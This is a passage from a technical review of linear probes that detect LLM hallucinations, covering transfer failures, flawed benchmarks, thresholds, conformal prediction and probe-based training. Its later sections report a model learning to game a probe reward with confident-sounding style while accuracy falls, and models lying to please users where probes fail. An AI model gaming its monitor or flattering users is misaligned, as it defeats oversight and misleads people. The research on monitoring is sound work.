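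The evidence is mostly correlational for errors on questions that a model does answer. Name recognition could explain part of what a probe detects on factual questions, which would fit the results Ashuach and colleagues got with names and nouns alone. A direct test would remove the recognition features and measure how much an error probe's AUROC falls.

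## Which errors go undetected, and when do probes stop working?

Probes on factual questions largely miss false answers about subjects the model recognises well, as we would expect if they mainly detect whether it recognises the subject. Probes also tend to fail on kinds of task that were missing from their training data, and a probe fitted to one model is of little use on another. Researchers disagree about how general the signal is, partly because flawed tests have made some detectors look better than they are.

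### False answers about familiar subjects

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because the name and the city often appear together in its training text. The same model may say that Brenda Johnston, about whom it has no information, was born in Portland. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls "Chicago" an associated hallucination and "Portland" an unassociated one.

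To sort errors this way, they gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 unfinished sentences based on facts from Wikidata. For each false answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended on the name. They counted an error as associated if its change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

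They then tested how well five detectors could tell correct answers from each type of error. Three are probes, each trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type. Of the other two, one uses the answer's probability and the other uses how many views the subject's Wikipedia page has. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
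|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, true or not. They compared last-token vectors within each group by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 25 of Llama, it averaged about 0.5 among unassociated errors, but only 0.2 among associated errors and among correct answers. This fits their conclusion, because when little information about the name reaches the last token, the vectors there mostly reflect the wording of the prompt and so resemble one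 another.

Part of the contrast follows from how errors are labeled. An error counts as unassociated when the name had little influence on it, so a probe can find it just by detecting weak influence. The researchers acknowledge this for their attention results. But the labeling doesn't explain why probes do poorly on associated errors. A probe that detected truth would separate a false birthplace from a true one regardless of how much the model relied on the name.

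Probes still catch some associated errors. On Llama's, the best probe reached 0.69, while answer probability did no better than guessing. That probe read only the last layer, and Azaria and Mitchell found a middle layer more informative, so a probe that reads a middle layer might catch somewhat more.

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, and 1% of those on the least popular. People presumably ask more often about well-known subjects, so these errors are probably more common in ordinary use than in the dataset.

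Training Llama to decline questions did not solve the problem. After fine-tuning on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type. It also declined 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate these two groups. Fine-tuning on associated errors instead raised their refusal rate to only 33%.

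### Errors on questions the model can answer

Models sometimes give false answers to questions they can answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. It counted a model as knowing an answer if the model got the question right six times out of six. It then repeated the known questions in four styles, for example with an instruction to be truthful or in the voice of a hesitant user, and between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong. Llama, for instance, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when instructed to be accurate.

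A linear probe that read the last token of the answer could recognise these errors. For Llama on TriviaQA, a probe trained on one style and tested on another came within 5% of a probe trained on the test style. The styles produced errors on rather different questions. Of the questions that went wrong in either of two styles, only 29 to 47% went wrong in both. The probe therefore seems to detect something that the errors share. But the styles all drew on the same pool of questions, so a new style is a much smaller change than a new task.

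Steering also affected the two groups of errors differently. On TriviaQA, shifting the activations of 48 attention heads towards those for correct answers fixed 13 to 21% of errors on questions the model could answer, and 5 to 7% on those it could not. Roy and colleagues, who did not separate the groups, had fixed none. The result supports the idea that steering can help only if the model has the fact. It is weaker evidence that the steering direction encodes truth, because almost any disturbance might return a model to the answer it usually gives.

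Between 9 and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Simhi and colleagues found that methods that withhold answers when output certainty is low did well on average but poorly on the confident errors. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had used similar scores to pick out those errors. More usefully, they found that a linear probe did almost as well on the confident errors as on the others.

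This looks more hopeful than the results for associated hallucinations, but the errors differ. In *HACK*, the model could have answered correctly, and the correct answer may conflict with the false one and leave a trace in the activations. Cheang and colleagues did not separate errors by whether the model could have answered correctly, and in many cases it may have learned only the false association. Similarly, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *DRIFT* that their detector cannot catch systematic errors that a model learned from incorrect training data, or logical errors during reasoning.

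### One direction or many?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on trivia did poorly on grade-school maths problems. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested transfer more widely. They trained a linear probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six, mainly using activations at the last token of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Probes transferred between TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all ask for general facts, but transfer to and from biology questions and two sets of maths problems was mostly poor.

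The researchers attribute this to the angles between the probes' weight vectors. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal, while the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a similarity above 0.7. But the activations have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a value near 0.5 indicates considerable overlap.

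They also trained sparse probes, which use only a few entries of the activation, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different entries. This is weak evidence too, because many entries carry similar information and a sparse probe keeps only some of them. For example, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), the sparse probes trained on Gemma 3 4B for biomedical questions and for Natural Questions shared no neurons (single units in the MLPs), yet each did better than chance on the other's questions.

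The transfer tests are more convincing than the geometry. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, its AUROC was substantially lower than when they trained a probe on the seventh task itself. A detector that combined 16 small neural networks did no better. But a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks nearly matched seven probes trained on one task each. One probe can therefore serve many tasks if its training data includes examples of each.

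Thresholds also transferred poorly to new tasks. The researchers wanted a probe trained on six tasks to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh. With default thresholds, it accepted 34% on average and at least 69% on the worst fifth of tasks. A much more cautious method of setting the threshold lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

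### Near chance on new datasets, or not

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report a sharper failure in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They trained detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions about supplied documents, summarise them, or turn structured data into text. They tested the detectors on SQuAD, which also asks questions about supplied passages. For Llama-2-7B, logistic regression on activations scored 0.514, and the best of five detectors scored 0.552.

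These detectors were weak even before transfer. With the settings used for transfer, logistic regression trained on one RAGTruth task scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on new examples of the same task, so its score had little room to fall. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also trained on RAGTruth but tested on HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. Summaries scored lowest even though RAGTruth contains summaries and no dialogue, so a shared task name is a poor predictor of transfer. The high question-answering scores probably overstate how well the probes work, because ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request, and their style may make them easy to detect.

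Bhatnagar and colleagues' results seem to contradict both studies. They trained a detector, a small neural network, on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for the question alone, then tested how well it transferred between TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and MMLU-Pro. Most AUROCs on new datasets were between 0.72 and 0.88, or between 0.75 and 0.93 when the detector also had access to the answer. They conclude that the detector does not depend on one dataset's peculiarities and could handle varied questions without retraining.

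The datasets can explain much of the difference between Bhatnagar's results and those of Azizian and colleagues. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions all contain general-knowledge questions, and Azizian's group also found good transfer between questions of that kind. Only MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 academic and professional subjects, is a clear change of task. Bhatnagar's detector was also more flexible and had far more training data than most, with about 31,000 labelled answers for TriviaQA alone. The model and the labels cannot explain the difference, since both studies used the same version of Qwen2.5-7B and took their labels from a language-model judge.

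Probes can still become less accurate when the subject changes but the format stays similar. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers across six domains and found an average AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. The classifiers used selected neurons instead of whole hidden states, which may have made them more sensitive to the change of domain.

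### General and specific directions together

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models have both general and domain-specific directions for truth, and that a probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of them. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these domains transferred well to the other four.

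The same probes did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model was lying to please a user. The researchers first asked the model a science question without context. They then added a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on that data scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance.

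But a single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. Two domains may therefore share a direction even if a probe trained on one does poorly on the other, because training on one domain may fail to find it. Azizian and colleagues got much the same result when they trained on all seven tasks, so the two studies' results differ less than their titles suggest.

A jointly trained probe may not have found one general direction. Azizian's group added up the weights of their seven separate probes, and the sum worked about as well as a probe trained on everything. A "general" direction could therefore be a sum of specific ones, as Ying and colleagues also suggest. The good transfer between their five types of statement is better evidence of something shared, though it comes from prepared statements rather than the model's own mistakes. Either way, a monitor will meet tasks that nobody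 thought to include in its training data.

The table compares the four studies.

| Study | What the probe judged | Labels | Main model | Result on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's short answers | Language-model judge | Qwen2.5-7B | Good between sets of general facts, poor for biology and maths |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Text based on supplied material | Human annotators (RAGTruth) | Llama-2-7B | Near chance |
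| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Questions, with or without the model's answers | GPT-4o as judge | Qwen2.5-7B | Mostly 0.72 to 0.88 from the question alone |
| Ying and colleagues | Prepared statements and lies | Mostly known from how the examples were made | Llama-3.3-70B | Good between types of statement, near chance on lies to please a user |

Ying and colleagues also replace the plain cosine with a version that accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ calculated on the test data, it is

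$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^T\, \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^T\, \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^T\, \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose two probes have weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. Their plain cosine is $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$, so they look nearly opposite. If the activation's two entries vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, the new measure is $(100 - 9)/(100 + 9) \approx 0.83$. The first entry varies so much more than the second that it largely determines both probes' scores, so they rank inputs in a similar order.

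This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The high figure is less impressive than it sounds because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe ranks examples from its own domain almost perfectly, any probe with closely matching scores must also rank them well. The measure also can't be used to identify a failure in advance, since calculating it requires a probe trained on the new domain.

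### Changing the model

Training a model as an assistant can change what a probe detects. Probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on lies told to please a user in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not had this training, and 0.59 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues found a similar drop in the 70-billion-parameter model, from 0.74 to 0.62.

Moving a probe to an unrelated model is a bigger change, because the probe's weights apply to particular entries of the activation, and entry 200 need not carry the same information in two separately trained models. A small pilot study in *CHORD* (2026) tested this with Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B, whose activations have the same number of entries. Three standard detectors, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and semantic entropy probes, worked well on the model they were trained on but fell to near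 chance on the others.

This is consistent with the finding that one model can judge another's text, because the probe stays with the model it was trained on and only the text changes. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) again found that judging another model's text works across model families on TriviaQA, and that the size of the reading model seemed to matter more than whether it had written the answer.

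Fitting a new probe to each model may not be enough either, because some models' activations may contain little useful information beyond output confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured this on Wikipedia text. The probes predicted the loss at each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514, but it fell to 0.289 after controlling for the highest output probability and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, these controls reduced the correlation by 60% on average.

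The remaining correlation varied a lot between models. The clearest comparison uses Pythia, a family of models trained with the same recipe. Three of them, all with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, had a remaining correlation of about 0.10, which Carmichael treats as too low to distinguish from noise. Six others ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. In one of the three models near 0.10, the signal was present early in training and then disappeared while the model kept getting better at predicting text.

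The word "determines" in the title is too strong. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector size, but their results differed, so the training recipe also matters. The 1-billion-parameter Llama kept a signal that the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions lacked, though Meta also trained these models differently.

It is also unclear how far this finding applies to false answers. Many different words can continue a Wikipedia sentence, so a high loss need not mean that the model was about to write something untrue. Other results don't follow the same pattern. Obeso and colleagues got good results from probes on Llama-3.1-8B, and Roy and colleagues' best Pythia probe was for Pythia-1.4B, one of the models where Carmichael found almost no signal. Neither study controlled for output confidence in this way, so neither refutes the finding.

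In Carmichael's practical test on question answering, a probe trained only on Wikipedia text flagged 20% of answers and caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence missed. Taken literally, this is worse than flagging 20% of answers at random, which would catch about one in five.

### How a test can flatter a probe

A detector can score well on a mix of tasks without detecting errors if some tasks have higher error rates than others. In RAGTruth, human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's texts based on structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues built a detector that simply flags every structured-data task and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.704 to 0.746 for four published detectors. One of these, ReDeEP, scored 0.732 on the combined tasks but 0.395, 0.577 and 0.636 on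 the separate tasks.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose there are 100 structured-data texts, 90 of them wrong, and 100 other texts, 40 of them wrong. Flagging all the structured-data texts catches 90 of 130 errors (69%) and wrongly flags 10 of 70 correct texts (14%). For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUROC is

$$0.5 + \frac{0.69 - 0.14}{2} \approx 0.77$$

A probe could easily do the same by accident. The structured data is in JSON, a distinctive format, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activations identified those prompts perfectly.

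Labels based on shared words can mislead in a similar way. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of its six words matches. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is $2/7 \approx 0.29$, so a cut-off of 0.3 would mark the answer as wrong. Longer answers are then more likely to count as errors, so a detector that responds to length looks better than it is. Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that a search for matching text can also mark a wrong answer as correct, because the written reasoning may mention the correct answer before reaching a wrong one.

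Exact matching is safer when answers are very short. Simhi and colleagues limited answers to five tokens, and when they checked 40 that did not match the reference, only one was essentially correct.

Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates a probe's score, especially when the data contain few errors. Suppose a useless probe is tried at 32 layers on 200 correct answers and 200 errors. Each layer's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the highest of 32 independent values would average about 0.56. With 380 correct answers and only 20 errors, the highest would average about 0.64. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still be large enough to make a useless probe appear modestly predictive.

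Bhatnagar and colleagues' main results use the best layer for each method and dataset, but their transfer tests use only layer 19. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also reports probes at their best layers, with AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions. The choice of layer could explain very little of a score that high. A more likely explanation is that HaluEval's artificial false answers are easy to recognise.

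### Testing a claim of generality

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing any new detector with simple classifiers and linear probes, and testing it on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it. Together with the other results, this suggests several checks for a detector that is supposed to work in general:

1. It should beat output confidence, answer length and a classifier that reads only the text, and it should do so within each task as well as on all of them combined.
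2. It should work on whole tasks left out of its training data, with the layer and threshold fixed beforehand. New questions from a familiar dataset are not enough.
3. It should catch confident errors about well-known subjects, with a separate AUROC for them, since a large number of easy errors can hide a failure on these.
4. Its score should follow the truth when a small change, such as adding "not", reverses the meaning of a statement.
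5. Someone should check a sample of the labels by hand for each new task, and the result should hold for more than one family of models after refitting.

The transfer result in *DRIFT* passes some of these checks because the layer stayed fixed and the labels did not depend on matching words. But three of its four datasets contain similar questions, and the study has no baseline that uses only the question's text and no separate score for confident errors. The result supports using one detector for many kinds of factual question, but not yet for whatever a user might ask.

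## What can be done with a warning?

To act on a risk score, an operator has to choose a threshold and decide what to do with answers that score above it. Both choices depend on how often the model is wrong and how serious its errors are, and AUROC doesn't measure either.

### Setting the threshold

If, for example, a model gets 5% of 10,000 questions wrong, a detector that catches 70% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct answers will flag 350 of the 500 errors and 950 of the 9,500 correct answers. Only 27% of the 1,300 flags point to an error, because correct answers far outnumber errors. The flags are still informative, since only 1.7% of the 8,700 unflagged answers are wrong.

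If the model got 35% of the questions wrong, 79% of the same detector's flags would be right. A test set with many errors can therefore make a detector look more useful than it would be on a more accurate model. The best probe in *Grounding Probes* had an F1 score of 0.763 when 35% of the test responses contained hallucinations, but only about 0.40 on responses from the two models with error rates near 10%. The same change in error rate would lower the illustrative detector's F1 from 0.74 to 0.54, so the error rate probably explains much of the probe's drop but not all of it.

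The right threshold also depends on costs. Suppose that checking an answer always corrects it if it is wrong. Let $C_e$ be the cost of letting an error through and $C_f$ the cost of checking a correct answer. For an answer with probability $p$ of being wrong, a check is worthwhile if

$$p\,C_e > (1-p)\,C_f, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{C_f}{C_e + C_f}$$

If an error does twice as much harm as a false alarm, the operator should check any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If it does twenty times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 5%.

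The next table continues the illustrative case, comparing the threshold above (loose) with a strict one that catches 40% of errors and flags 2% of correct answers. Losses are in multiples of the loss from one false alarm.

| Policy | Missed errors | False alarms | Total cost if an error costs 2 | Total cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Strict threshold | 300 | 190 | 790 | 6,190 |
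| Loose threshold | 150 | 950 | 1,250 | 3,950 |
| Check everything | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

The loose threshold is the best of the four policies when errors do serious harm, but it is worse than having no detector when they do little. The formula requires calibrated probabilities, which many probes do not provide. An operator without them can still make a table like this one by trying several thresholds on labelled answers from their own application.

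### Choosing a response

The table compares what a system can do with a flagged answer.

| Response | Most useful when | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A wrong answer does more harm than none | Correct answers that the user never gets | The user guesses, or asks a worse source |
| Ask the user | The question is ambiguous | The user's time | The user cannot supply a missing fact |
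| Look up a source | A document contains the answer | A search and a longer prompt | The source is wrong or out of date |
| Sample again | The model is sometimes right | More generation | The model repeats the same false answer |
| Use a stronger model | The stronger model has learned the fact | A higher price per answer | Both models make the same mistake |
| Call a person | The stakes are high | Time and wages | Frequent false alarms make reviewers careless |

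The best response to a warning depends partly on why the model is likely to be wrong, which can't be determined from a single risk score. It also depends on the number of flags. If a person took three minutes to check each flag, the loose threshold would require 65 hours, or about 11 minutes per error found. The strict threshold would require 19.5 hours, or about 6 minutes per error.

Some direct evidence supports sampling again. In a Stanford student report, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether its answer would be correct. Choosing the attempt with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.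 Stopping at the first attempt whose score passed a threshold gave 67.5% accuracy with an average of 6.3 attempts.

The same probe worked for deciding when to abstain. When the model answered only the cases that passed a threshold, about half of them, 98% of its answers were correct. These results are unusually good, and they come from a narrow task on which the model was often but not always wrong. Sampling again would help much less with a birth year the model had never learned.

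### Answering only some of the questions

Abstaining can lower the error rate, but the system then answers fewer questions. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the illustrative case, withholding all 1,300 flagged answers gives a coverage of 87% and a selective risk of 1.7%, compared with 5% when the system answers every question. Changing the threshold changes both values, and plotting them for each threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

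The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it in one number. With $n$ answers in order from most to least confident, and $R(k/n)$ as the error rate among the top $k$,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} R(k/n)$$

The five answers that illustrated AUROC earlier had risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 for the errors and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the correct answers. As answers are added one at a time from the lowest risk to the highest, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The AURC is the mean of these rates, about 0.20, and a lower value is better. A perfect order would give 0.13, and a random one would average 0.40, the overall error rate.

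Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, used AURC to test a new kind of probe input. At the last token of the prompt, they recorded the vector $m_\ell$ that the MLP in each layer adds to the residual stream. The running sum $s_\ell = m_1 + \dots + m_\ell$ traces a path through the layers, which they described with eleven measures per layer. One of these, cumulative coherence, compares the distance from start to finish with the length of the path:

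$$\frac{\lVert s_\ell \rVert}{\sum_{k \le \ell} \lVert m_k \rVert}$$

If two layers add $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, the coherence is $5/7 \approx 0.71$. If they add $(3, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, it is $1/5 = 0.2$, because the later layer cancels most of the earlier one's change. Other measures track sudden turns and how early the path points towards its endpoint. A logistic regression combined these measures with the probability of the model's chosen answer.

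The researchers tested this on nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probe had a lower AURC than the answer probability alone in 41 of the 45 combinations and was at most 0.2 points worse in the other four (AURC is multiplied by 100 here). The gain was large where answer probability ranked errors badly, as for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU (from 50.5 to 28.7), and small where it already worked well, as for Qwen2.5-14B on the same questions (from 11.1 to 10.9). For Qwen2.5-72B, some wrong answers had the highest answer probabilities, so even a system that answered only the few questions with the highest probabilities would have made mistakes. With the probe, the risk stayed low up to a coverage of about 50 to 60%.

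The shape of the path does not seem to contain more information than the activations themselves. A neural network that read the full hidden states sometimes did far better than the path measures. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions about document summaries, its AURC was 13.0, compared with 21.1 for the path measures and 42.2 for answer probability. The path measures are easier to interpret, but there are eleven per layer, which still makes hundreds of inputs. The baseline, answer probability, was a single untrained number, so the gain over a stronger baseline might be smaller. Each probe was specific to one model and one dataset, and in preliminary tests on unseen datasets the method beat answer probability only some of the time.

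### Conformal prediction in plain steps

A threshold that worked on past data may not work on future data. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee, under one assumption. With a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 labelled examples that the probe did not train on.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the probe gave to the correct label from 1. A high score means the probe did badly.
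3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new input, compute this score for every possible label, and keep the labels that score no higher than the cut-off.

If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the labels that remain will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. This is because the correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

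This guarantee is an average over all inputs, including those for which several labels remain. Suppose there are two labels and the probe keeps both for 50 of 100 inputs. For the other 50, it keeps one label, which is correct 40 times. The correct label remains in 90 of the 100 cases, as guaranteed, but when only one label remains, it is correct only 80% of the time.

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on activations at the last token of the prompt, mainly from Llama-3.1-8B. The probes predicted what the model would go on to do, such as which option it would choose after writing an explanation. They then used held-out prompts to find the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of a probe's predictions were right. When the probe's confidence is above that threshold, the system uses its prediction and skips generation.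 Otherwise, the model runs as usual.

The 90% accuracy among confident predictions is better understood as a target that the probe reached on the held-out prompts than as a guarantee. Ashok and May say that the four-step procedure gives a provable guarantee on the probe's error, but the standard theorem covers the procedure's average over all inputs, not the confident predictions alone. The figure measures how well the probe predicts the model's behaviour, so the model's answer may still be false even when the probe is right.

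The method cut the computation used for generation by an average of 65% across 27 text classification datasets, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

The probe made confident predictions on only some prompts, but these were fairly reliable. When predicting whether the model would decline to answer, it was confident on 15% of prompts in one set of questions, 44% in another and 83% in a set of harmful and harmless requests, and these predictions were right more than 90% of the time. When predicting whether the model would fail to produce the requested JSON format, its accuracy fell as low as 84%, below the target, and it made no confident predictions on one of three datasets. It was confident on only about 4% of prompts when predicting whether the model would have low confidence in its answer.

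Ashok and May's probes for whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong did little better than guessing, which seems to conflict with the results of Eusebi and colleagues. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and activations from the last token of the prompt. But Ashok and May's model wrote an explanation before answering, whereas Eusebi and colleagues' models answered immediately, so their activations came from the moment of choosing.

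### When the inputs change

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. In practice, future inputs have to resemble the calibration set.

Suppose a probe is right on 91% of ordinary inputs but only 50% of inputs in an unfamiliar language. If the unfamiliar inputs make up 2% of the calibration set, overall accuracy is about 90%, so the probe meets its target even though it does no better than chance on those inputs. If their share later rises to 30%, accuracy falls to 79%. The guarantee is therefore least helpful for unusual inputs, and operators may especially want a guarantee for those.

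Ashok and May's results fit this concern. When they trained and calibrated probes on other datasets for the same kind of task, the probes saved even more of the computation used for generation (81%), but average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy had risen slightly when the training and test data came from the same datasets. The probes were probably too confident on unfamiliar data, though the two averages cover different sets of tasks. As a precaution, operators can measure each input's distance from the calibration set and send distant inputs to a person or a stronger model, whatever the probe predicts. They can also recalibrate on recent inputs, but they need new labels for this.

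### Using probes to train the model

None of these responses changes the model itself. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes those with a high score, or reward, more likely. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, applied this to Gemma-3-12B-IT in four steps:

1. The model writes a long factual answer. One probe locates the claims in it, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination.
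2. If the estimate passes a threshold, the model looks at the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim and writes a suitable response.
3. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. During training, they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.
4. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic, which also come from the original model. Training lasted about 360 steps.

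Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web for facts, labelled the training data for all four probes. In use, the trained model writes 32 possible responses to each flagged claim. The system chooses the most common action, inserts into the answer the response with the best probe score for that action, and lets the model continue.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 hallucinations the original model would have produced, the trained model avoided 10 without any monitor. Inserting corrections and retractions into the text prevented another 35, apparently because the model became more cautious and built less on earlier mistakes. The corrections and retractions directly resolved another 13. So 48 of the 58 percentage points depended on running the probes while the model wrote.

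Training contributed more than 10 points, though, because it also improved the responses to flagged claims. The original model, with the same monitor and inserted responses, achieved a reduction of about 30%. By that comparison, training accounts for nearly half of the total reduction.

When the monitor flagged a claim, it was right about 85% of the time, but it caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of the caught hallucinations, retracted 36% and handled the rest badly. Out of every 100 hallucinations, the model therefore corrected about 12 and retracted about 20.

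Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled both the training data and the test results, which may favour the method, although the researchers also checked examples by hand. The method barely changed most benchmark scores, but MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. With responses inserted, the model made about 7% fewer factual claims, so a small part of the reduction may come from saying less.

The main attraction is low cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary on the company's website, gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for the whole training run.

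### When the model learns to please the probe

In the Countdown experiment, using a probe's estimates as the training reward made the model much less accurate. Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the exact check of each answer with the probe's estimate of how likely it was to be correct. Over 100 training steps, the average estimate rose to 0.99 while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. When they started from an earlier version of the model, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

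The model had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. The researchers counted seven markers of this style, such as "step by step" and claims to have checked the result. Before this training, 15% of responses contained at least three markers, and responses with more of them were somewhat more likely to be correct. After training from the earlier version, every response contained at least three, and the number of markers was almost unrelated to correctness. In one case the model had to reach 25 but proposed $(62 - 58) \times (89 - 68)$, which is 84.

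This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is a target. A probe learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training data, including style. That may be good enough for ordinary answers, but reinforcement learning rewards any text that scores highly, and a confident style is much easier to learn than better arithmetic. The model ends up writing text unlike anything in the probe's training data, and the probe's score is then a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

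Goodfire argues that its method avoids this because the probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model can raise its reward only by changing its text, not its own activations. But changing the text was enough to fool the Stanford probe, so freezing the copy protects against only one way of gaming the probes. The better evidence for Goodfire's method is that hallucinations fell after training when Gemini, with web search, was used as a separate judge. The reward probes also remained about as useful for choosing responses when they read the trained model's activations.

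The results may differ because Gemma is a much larger model and its reward included ratings of readability and relevance. Goodfire may also have stopped training before any collapse, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further training could change the result. In one of the Stanford runs, the probe's estimate stayed close to the true accuracy for about 30 steps before the two diverged. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested rewards on only one task and one very small model, so their result shows that collapse can happen but not how common it is.

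They also tried multiplying the probe's estimate by the exact check, so that a wrong answer could receive at most a tenth of the full reward. This prevented the collapse, but the gain over using the exact check alone was too small to be conclusive. Most factual writing can't easily be checked exactly, which is why someone would want to use a probe. Anyone who trains on a probe should at least keep an independent test of accuracy and stop if the probe's estimates diverge from its results.

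### Cost and access

A probe adds very little computation to a model that is already running. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Llama-2-7B took about 4.3 seconds to generate a response, and two of the probes each scored a response in less than 2 milliseconds. Storing activations can be a bigger problem. The study stored 24 megabytes of activations per response because it used every layer and 96 tokens, whereas one vector of 4,096 numbers at the same precision takes about 8 kilobytes.

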